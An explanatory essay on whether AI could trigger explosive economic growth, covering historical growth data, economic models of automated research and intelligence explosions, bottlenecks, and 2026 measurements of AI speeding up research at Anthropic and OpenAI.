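In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel rejects the claim that, for most of human history, the economy's growth rate has risen in proportion to its size. He thinks the early data are too poor to support the claim, and that a one-off change at the industrial revolution is a better reading of the record.

Kremer's own table supports Garfinkel's view. Population grew about 0.12% a year from 1000 BC to the year 1, but only about 0.04% a year over the next thousand years, although there were several times as many people to have ideas. Such a long slowdown is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger populations always speed up growth.

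DeLong has come to a similar view. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong, 2013), he writes that the great rupture was the long nineteenth century, and that we may never again see such profound change so quickly.

In comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong thing. B doesn't have to be 1 for growth to accelerate. It only has to be above zero, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is well above zero. He is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't rule out a single break. If growth was very slow for millennia and then jumped, a smooth curve fitted to the whole period would also give a B above zero, because the fast growth all comes at the end, when the economy is large.

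Kremer's better answer is that population growth began speeding up long before industrialization. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. The first increase in the growth rate is far too large for bad data to explain. The second is small and depends on the faster growth after 1000.

Karnofsky's argument relies on accelerating growth. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration and says he is far from confident. That seems fair. Growth rose enormously with farming and again with industry, and we can't tell from the data whether these were two separate events or parts of one process. Garfinkel's reading removes a reason to expect another acceleration, but even on that reading, growth has changed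 drastically at least once.

### Slower growth and fewer children

The last half-century is the best-measured part of the record, but it is also the part that least fits a pattern of accelerating growth. Growth in the United States and other rich countries has slowed since the 1970s. The blog post *The next singularity will change everything* (Fabius Maximus, 2019) cites books on this slowdown by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, and adds that productivity growth peaked in the 1940s even though the number of researchers has soared since. Growth in world output held up better, partly because of one-time catch-up growth in countries like China.

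Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity goes up by 1 each year, it grows by 2% when it stands at 50 but only 1% when it reaches 100. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasts fit it too. Philippon estimates that the yearly amount itself increased suddenly around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

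Defenders of acceleration reply that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. The economic historian Joel Mokyr also seems unimpressed by the pessimists. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017), he says that economists have "revived the specter of slow growth" and calls their outlook "doomster".

Roodman adds that growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as the resources going into research grow fast enough. He uses a number to measure how existing knowledge affects further progress, with zero meaning no effect and negative values meaning that it hinders progress. American data since 1930 suggest a value of about −3, and growth in his model still explodes at any value above −9.

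But in that economy, higher output leads to more people and so more inventors, and this is no longer happening. Richer countries now have fewer children, and the worldwide average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

In the economist Charles Jones's models, the long-run growth rate of technology is n / (1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate and φ measures how much existing technology helps people find more. If φ is below 1, growth fades towards zero once population stops growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones considered what happens if population shrinks.

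Suppose each person adds the same amount to technology every year and population falls by 1% a year. Then everyone who lives from this year on would together add only as much technology as today's population could add in 100 years, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Living standards would level off while the population kept shrinking.

The United States offers some evidence against tying growth this closely to population. Its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew very steadily, averaging 1.7% a year. However, Americans also use ideas from abroad, and world population growth was accelerating for most of that time. More importantly, AI might take over the work of inventing, in which case the number of people would no longer matter.

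### What a fitted curve can tell us

The record is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 2% or 3% a year. Growth has been this fast for only about two centuries, and earlier rates were far lower. Someone in 1700 who projected past growth forwards would have missed the industrial revolution. A forecast that rules out another large change, in either direction, is overconfident.

The curves are much less useful for predicting dates. Roodman's hyperbola projects output of $500 trillion by 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019, three times the rate of the previous two decades. Hanson's growth modes fit the same history and allow the next jump to come next decade or in the middle of the next century. Additive growth fits modern productivity and implies that the growth rate will gradually fall.

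More data from the past won't settle which of these to believe, because they differ on whether the cause of the old acceleration still operates. For most of history, growth in output was mostly growth in population, and the curves describe a world in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. In the twentieth century, more output stopped leading to more people. If nothing replaces that link, the hyperbola describes a process that has already ended, and 2047 has no special significance. If machines that do research can replace it, growth could speed up again, but its timing and pace would have little to do with ancient population figures.

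## Economic models of a growth explosion

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI could restart the old loop between people and ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises his version, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

Explosive growth means world output growing many times faster than it does today. Davidson used a common threshold of 30% a year, at which the economy doubles about every two years and eight months. He estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI will arrive in time for growth to reach that rate by 2100. This is mostly a forecast about AI, and human-level AI could arrive without growth exploding. Economists have since worked out fairly precisely what else explosive growth would require.

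### The threshold for acceleration

Most of their models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly increase in A = A¹⁻ᵇ × Lᵐ

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The number m measures returns to labour. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If m is lower, they make less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same team adds the same amount to A every year, however advanced technology already is, so percentage growth keeps falling.

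Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = Lᵐ ÷ Aᵇ

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down as A rises. Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A stand for how efficiently the software uses them. When A doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and (leaving out a constant) the equation becomes:

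growth rate of A = Aᵐ ÷ Aᵇ = Aᵐ⁻ᵇ

This has the same form as the curve Roodman fitted to world output, with m − b in place of his B. Growth accelerates if m is larger than b.

These examples use b = 1. If m/b is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.15 (2 to the power 0.2), so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If m/b is 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.81, so the next takes 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, technology at 1.2 improves a thousandfold in under six years and reaches infinity before the end of the eighth year. At 0.7, the same thousandfold improvement takes 30 years, and the tenth doubling alone takes six and a half years.

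An intelligence explosion is a rapid speed-up of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He thought that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would "unquestionably" set one off, because it could design better machines. He was too sure, because in the equation, if m/b is 0.7, machines can go on designing better machines forever while each improvement takes longer than the last.

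Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that "labour explosion" would be a better name than "intelligence explosion" for what the equation describes, because more efficient software gives a company more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

### What past progress suggests

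Nobody can observe m and b directly, but if technology and research effort have both grown steadily, m/b equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Taking logarithms to convert these multiples into growth rates gives m/b = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

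He compares this with earlier estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Erdil and colleagues. They cover different kinds of software:

| Software | Estimated by | m/b | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
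| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so even if AI did all the research, we couldn't tell from these data whether progress would speed up or slow down.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) supports the optimistic end of the table. It relies on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which it gives as 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

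All such estimates depend on what counts as research effort, which is hard to decide. AI companies have hired many more people, but they have also bought far more computing power for experiments. If that computing power contributed to past progress, the ratio for labour alone is too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort as a whole had grown that fast, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give a ratio of 0.77 instead of 1.07.

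### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The calculations so far assume AI that can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI, which does only some of it, already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

They treat the feedback loop as a chain of three links and multiply the strengths of the links. In the first link, more research effort makes software more efficient. Research effort and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this link's strength at 1. In the second, more efficient software makes AI more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests, and doubling efficiency raises it by about 4.5 points. In the third, more capable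 AI adds to research effort.

The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which means each point must add about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from AI companies' reports of their engineers' productivity that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the effect of each point has been growing. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains are still below the threshold and probably getting closer to it.

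That conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they measure different things. If efficiency improved tenfold a year and research effort still tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. At 1.5-fold, the threshold would be about 42%, and today's AI would be far below it. The 9% is also rough, because it comes from self-reported gains. Outsiders could check it more easily if the companies published what they spend on running AI for their own research.

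### Loops through chips and money

AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build more of them. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough odds that each of these feedback loops could keep progress accelerating by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The order makes sense, since a company that builds more chips gets more computing power without needing new ideas. But the likelier loops are also slower, because factories take years to build, while new software can be used at once.

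These odds are judgements. Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who developed some of the mathematics the piece relied on, then worked out the general case with Davidson and Anton Korinek. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

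An explosion is easier to achieve than it looks when we study software alone, because other feedback loops can add to the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues derive a simplified model in which the strengths of the loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 could not sustain acceleration by itself. If extra revenue also paid for enough chips to add another 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

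In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, output goes to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. That 5% is strikingly small, but the simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which is the hardest part, and it doesn't predict when that will happen.

Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature found that research may not be the most important thing to automate. If machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without faster invention, because the number of workers would no longer limit output. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Robots that build factories may therefore affect world output more than automated programming does.

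### Weak links

The main objection to these models is that the work AI can't speed up limits how much faster research can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and AI can speed up 90 weeks of the work. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 weeks, which is about five times as fast as before. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project still takes 10 weeks, so the gain is at most tenfold.

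Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in 2017. They found that AI could in principle replace people in coming up with ideas, leading to infinite growth. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their paper as showing that the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve would still hold growth back. As other sectors become cheap and abundant, people spend more of their money on the slow-improving ones, which eventually determine how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

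Charles Jones has since described the slow parts as "weak links". In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate work in both production and research, but growth is still slow to take off. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, this is because the remaining tasks need human labour, which improves slowly, and doing more of the other tasks cannot easily make up for them. Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar case for individual fields, from cancer treatment to software design. He argues that the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Even if AI is extremely productive at its tasks, it can have very little effect if they are only a small share of the work.

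AI research has weak links of its own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code could only double the speed. AI will probably help most with this kind of work, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster and much harder to check whether a new AI system design is good. Progress could then come in a burst that ends when the easy gains run out.

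The standard reply is that the remaining 10% will shrink. If AI learned to do 99% of the work, the maximum gain would be a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

### Automation that never finishes

Tadepalli tries to measure this. He finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In the simplest models they can, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

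An explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each. Far exceeding the threshold on one doesn't make up for falling short on the other. In this model, AI never automates research completely, but an explosion can still occur if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

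To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. Combining these with data on how long different tasks take people, he finds that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people. Four doublings would cut the human share from 10% to about 0.25%.

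His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and, as in the table, 1.07 for efficiency. Each needs to be above 1, so efficiency barely passes. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% describes how his chosen ranges overlap, not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and that different ranges would change it. He learns more by asking which input matters most. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

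His figure for capability seems less reliable than its size suggests. It comes from 96 tasks in METR's tests, most of which have clear instructions and a clear measure of success, and it depends on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. But choosing what to work on, which may take a researcher only an afternoon, could be the last thing AI learns to do well.

### Waiting for experiments and training runs

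AI researchers spend some of their time waiting for computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers might not achieve much without computers to test their ideas on.

How much this matters depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a company can only test an idea at nearly full size, each new generation needs larger and more expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't then produce an explosion. If small experiments are informative enough, it might. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but nobody knows how far this will go. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49% applies only if experiments aren't the bottleneck.

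Ord's paper centres on the fact that training takes time as well as computers. The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately started work on a slightly better successor. Real systems improve in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a toy example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. But this requires the time per doubling to shrink toward zero. If no doubling can take less than three months, about what a large training run takes now, growth stays finite, and computers eventually get 16 times as fast each year.

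Ord proves that this holds generally. If there is a shortest possible generation time, growth can't reach infinity by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. Only a finite number of generations fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times fall quickly towards zero.

This result still allows very rapid growth. Suppose each generation adds the square of its own ability, so that an AI with ability 1 builds one with ability 1 + 1² = 2, which builds one with ability 2 + 2² = 6. The next three have abilities of 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each generation takes three months, the whole sequence takes 15 months. As Ord says, nobody working on these models seems to expect ability to become literally infinite. They expect rapid growth until some limit stops it, and his argument mainly shows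 that the time needed to train and test new systems is one of those limits.

### From AI research to the whole economy

An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily cause explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which help the rest of the economy. AI might keep improving at writing efficient code, and at other work that computers can check quickly, without getting much better at running a hospital. The feedback loop inside AI companies would then accelerate while economic output barely changed.

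Most economists' forecasts of output growth are far below 30% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) found that low estimates of AI's effect are no more than a few percent of GDP over a decade. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the best-known economist with a low estimate, roughly multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the saving on each task. For example, if AI took over 5% of the work in the economy and cut the cost of that work by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%, spread over however many years the change took.

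This is a sensible way to estimate what existing tools will do to existing jobs, but it's of little use for predicting an explosion because it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention. O'Neill and colleagues similarly argue that low estimates in general cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, while high estimates assume AI that can do nearly everything people can. So the two sets of estimates are mostly for the effects of different technologies.

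In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that applies to better AI too. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, and faster invention does little to speed up the last one. Hospitals, banks and governments also have good reasons to be slow, since mistakes there can do serious damage.

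A recent survey fits this view. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), whose results Cunningham and colleagues report, asked more than 5,000 executives about AI. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

But slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow an intelligence explosion, because the companies that build AI are also the first to use it in research. They need only enough money for chips, and so far most of that has come from investors who expect future profits. Slow adoption is a much better reason to doubt explosive growth in output, at least early on. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even very capable AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments, new supply chains and regulators. Slow adoption would matter less if AI could eventually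 run whole businesses, because new firms built around AI could then replace the slow ones.

### How well one kind of work can replace another

People who expect an explosion and people who expect bottlenecks use much the same equations. Tadepalli says that the mechanics of his model are almost identical to those in Jones and Tonetti's. The two sides differ most on the value of the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At 0, more of one input can't make up for the shortage at all, just as extra left shoes don't help someone short of right ones. At any value below 1, the scarce input eventually limits total output.

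Depending on the elasticity, σ, automating 90% of research tasks could bring a useful improvement or something close to an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, if AI does 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research can speed up by at most a factor of 10 to the power 1/(1 − σ). If σ is 0, the limit is tenfold, as in the example of the 100-week project. At 0.5 it is a hundredfold. At 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, it is about 370-fold, and at 0.83, the top of his range, it is more than 700,000-fold.

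Nobody has measured this number well. Models of AI and growth usually use a value between 0.5 and 0.67, but these values are based on how easily machines have replaced workers across the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it directly for AI companies, from how the companies' use of staff and computing power changed with their relative prices. Their results ranged from no substitution to fairly easy substitution.

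In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true elasticity would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, because he assumes that AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks at the recent pace. With his other central estimates, capability progress would pass the threshold (at about 1.35) even if the elasticity were 0. The elasticity matters far more if AI remains unable to do some of the work for a long time, as people who worry about weak links expect.

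AI companies could do a lot to settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the companies assign research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

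## Measurements of AI progress and forecasts of its timing

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He had no direct way to measure how close AI was to automating research, so he combined several indirect estimates. Researchers now have much better data on what AI systems can do, most of it collected since 2025.

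### Karnofsky's evidence in 2021

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Effort so far, without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The forecast in Cold Takes relies most on the *biological anchors* method, which Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy. The method estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford that. As a made-up example, suppose the training would cost $1 trillion today and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After 25 years the price would have halved ten times, and the same training would cost about $1 billion, which a large company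 could pay.

The method requires a guess about how much computing a brain does, and it assumes that computing power is the main thing missing. Karnofsky later wrote that he used the method to set rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it.

The survey asked specifically about "human-level machine intelligence". Some researchers got a slightly different question and gave much later dates. Karnofsky didn't think AI researchers had thought very hard about the matter. He compared relying on them to relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change, since building a technology and forecasting its effects are different skills.

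The third row of the table uses only how long people have tried to build transformative AI, how much they have invested, and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded. On that basis alone, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is one in five, so Karnofsky's two-thirds estimate depends heavily on the other two rows. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* judged his figures reasonable in light of the reports he used, which suggests he summarized the reports well but doesn't test the reports themselves.

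### How long a task AI can do

The best-known measurement since then is METR's *time horizon*, which Tadepalli used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the model try each task about six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's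 GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days.

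By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. A model that can do nearly all the tasks fails too few of them to show where its limit is.

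The doubling time of METR's trend is better established than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

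A straight line on METR's chart also doesn't have to mean steady progress in ability, because some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have barely more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

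METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

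This is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon, as Tadepalli's model does. AI companies can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer. It's harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### The pace of research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests and has no 16-hour ceiling. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. Each five-point gain has coincided with roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every four months.

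In autumn 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates of the speedup from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

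METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The increase was 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's part was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old rate. That alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

These figures are the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. That evidence matters to a dispute over what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. But the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists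 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depended on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered one of the assessment's co-authors a job during the project, and that the co-author declined.

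The speed-up also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Even if the rate did nearly double, that doesn't show that it will keep rising. A company that got one large benefit from coding agents and a company in the early stages of an intelligence explosion could have the same scores so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for caution that METR itself gave. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

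Anthropic's own public finding was a little more modest. In August 2026 it reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

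Anthropic hasn't reported a sustained doubling that it attributes to AI. METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is less than a doubling, but a twofold speed-up is well within the uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research there, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising the company's analysis in the following weeks.

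The staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, which The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments.

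OpenAI published more detail about itself and found a smaller effect. In *Research acceleration*, it estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are the company's own figures, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

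The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median staff member said 40% of their team's headcount. Yet by OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% more than Epoch's figure of 14. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which reports these numbers, adds that OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models.

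The figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and roughly 1.2 for OpenAI aren't directly comparable, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's figure is compared with a rate for the whole industry. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with rivals. Still, OpenAI's result is a good reason not to treat a doubling as the general pace of AI progress.

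### Effects outside the tests

Naam mainly objects that tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours. On real tasks inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from test scores were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

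Part of the gap arises because METR's testers, like new hires, have never seen the project. Someone who knows it well might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. That still leaves at least a threefold gap, probably because real work is messier and harder to score.

The choice of 80% also matters a lot. OpenAI's agents succeed at nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, so they are much more useful than "16 minutes" implies to someone who can check the results and discard the failures, though not to someone who needs the work to be right the first time.

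Effects on the wider economy are slower still. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effects at their own firms. Better AI won't necessarily change this soon. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that human-level AI takes under three years after its release to spread through society, and a 50% chance that it takes under ten. These estimates include the time needed for regulation and for fitting the AI to particular jobs.

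If the delay is about a decade, human-level AI in 2030 would transform most workplaces around 2040. That is well within this century, so today's low productivity figures are only weak evidence against Karnofsky's dates, though they are stronger evidence against forecasts that the whole economy will change within a year or two.

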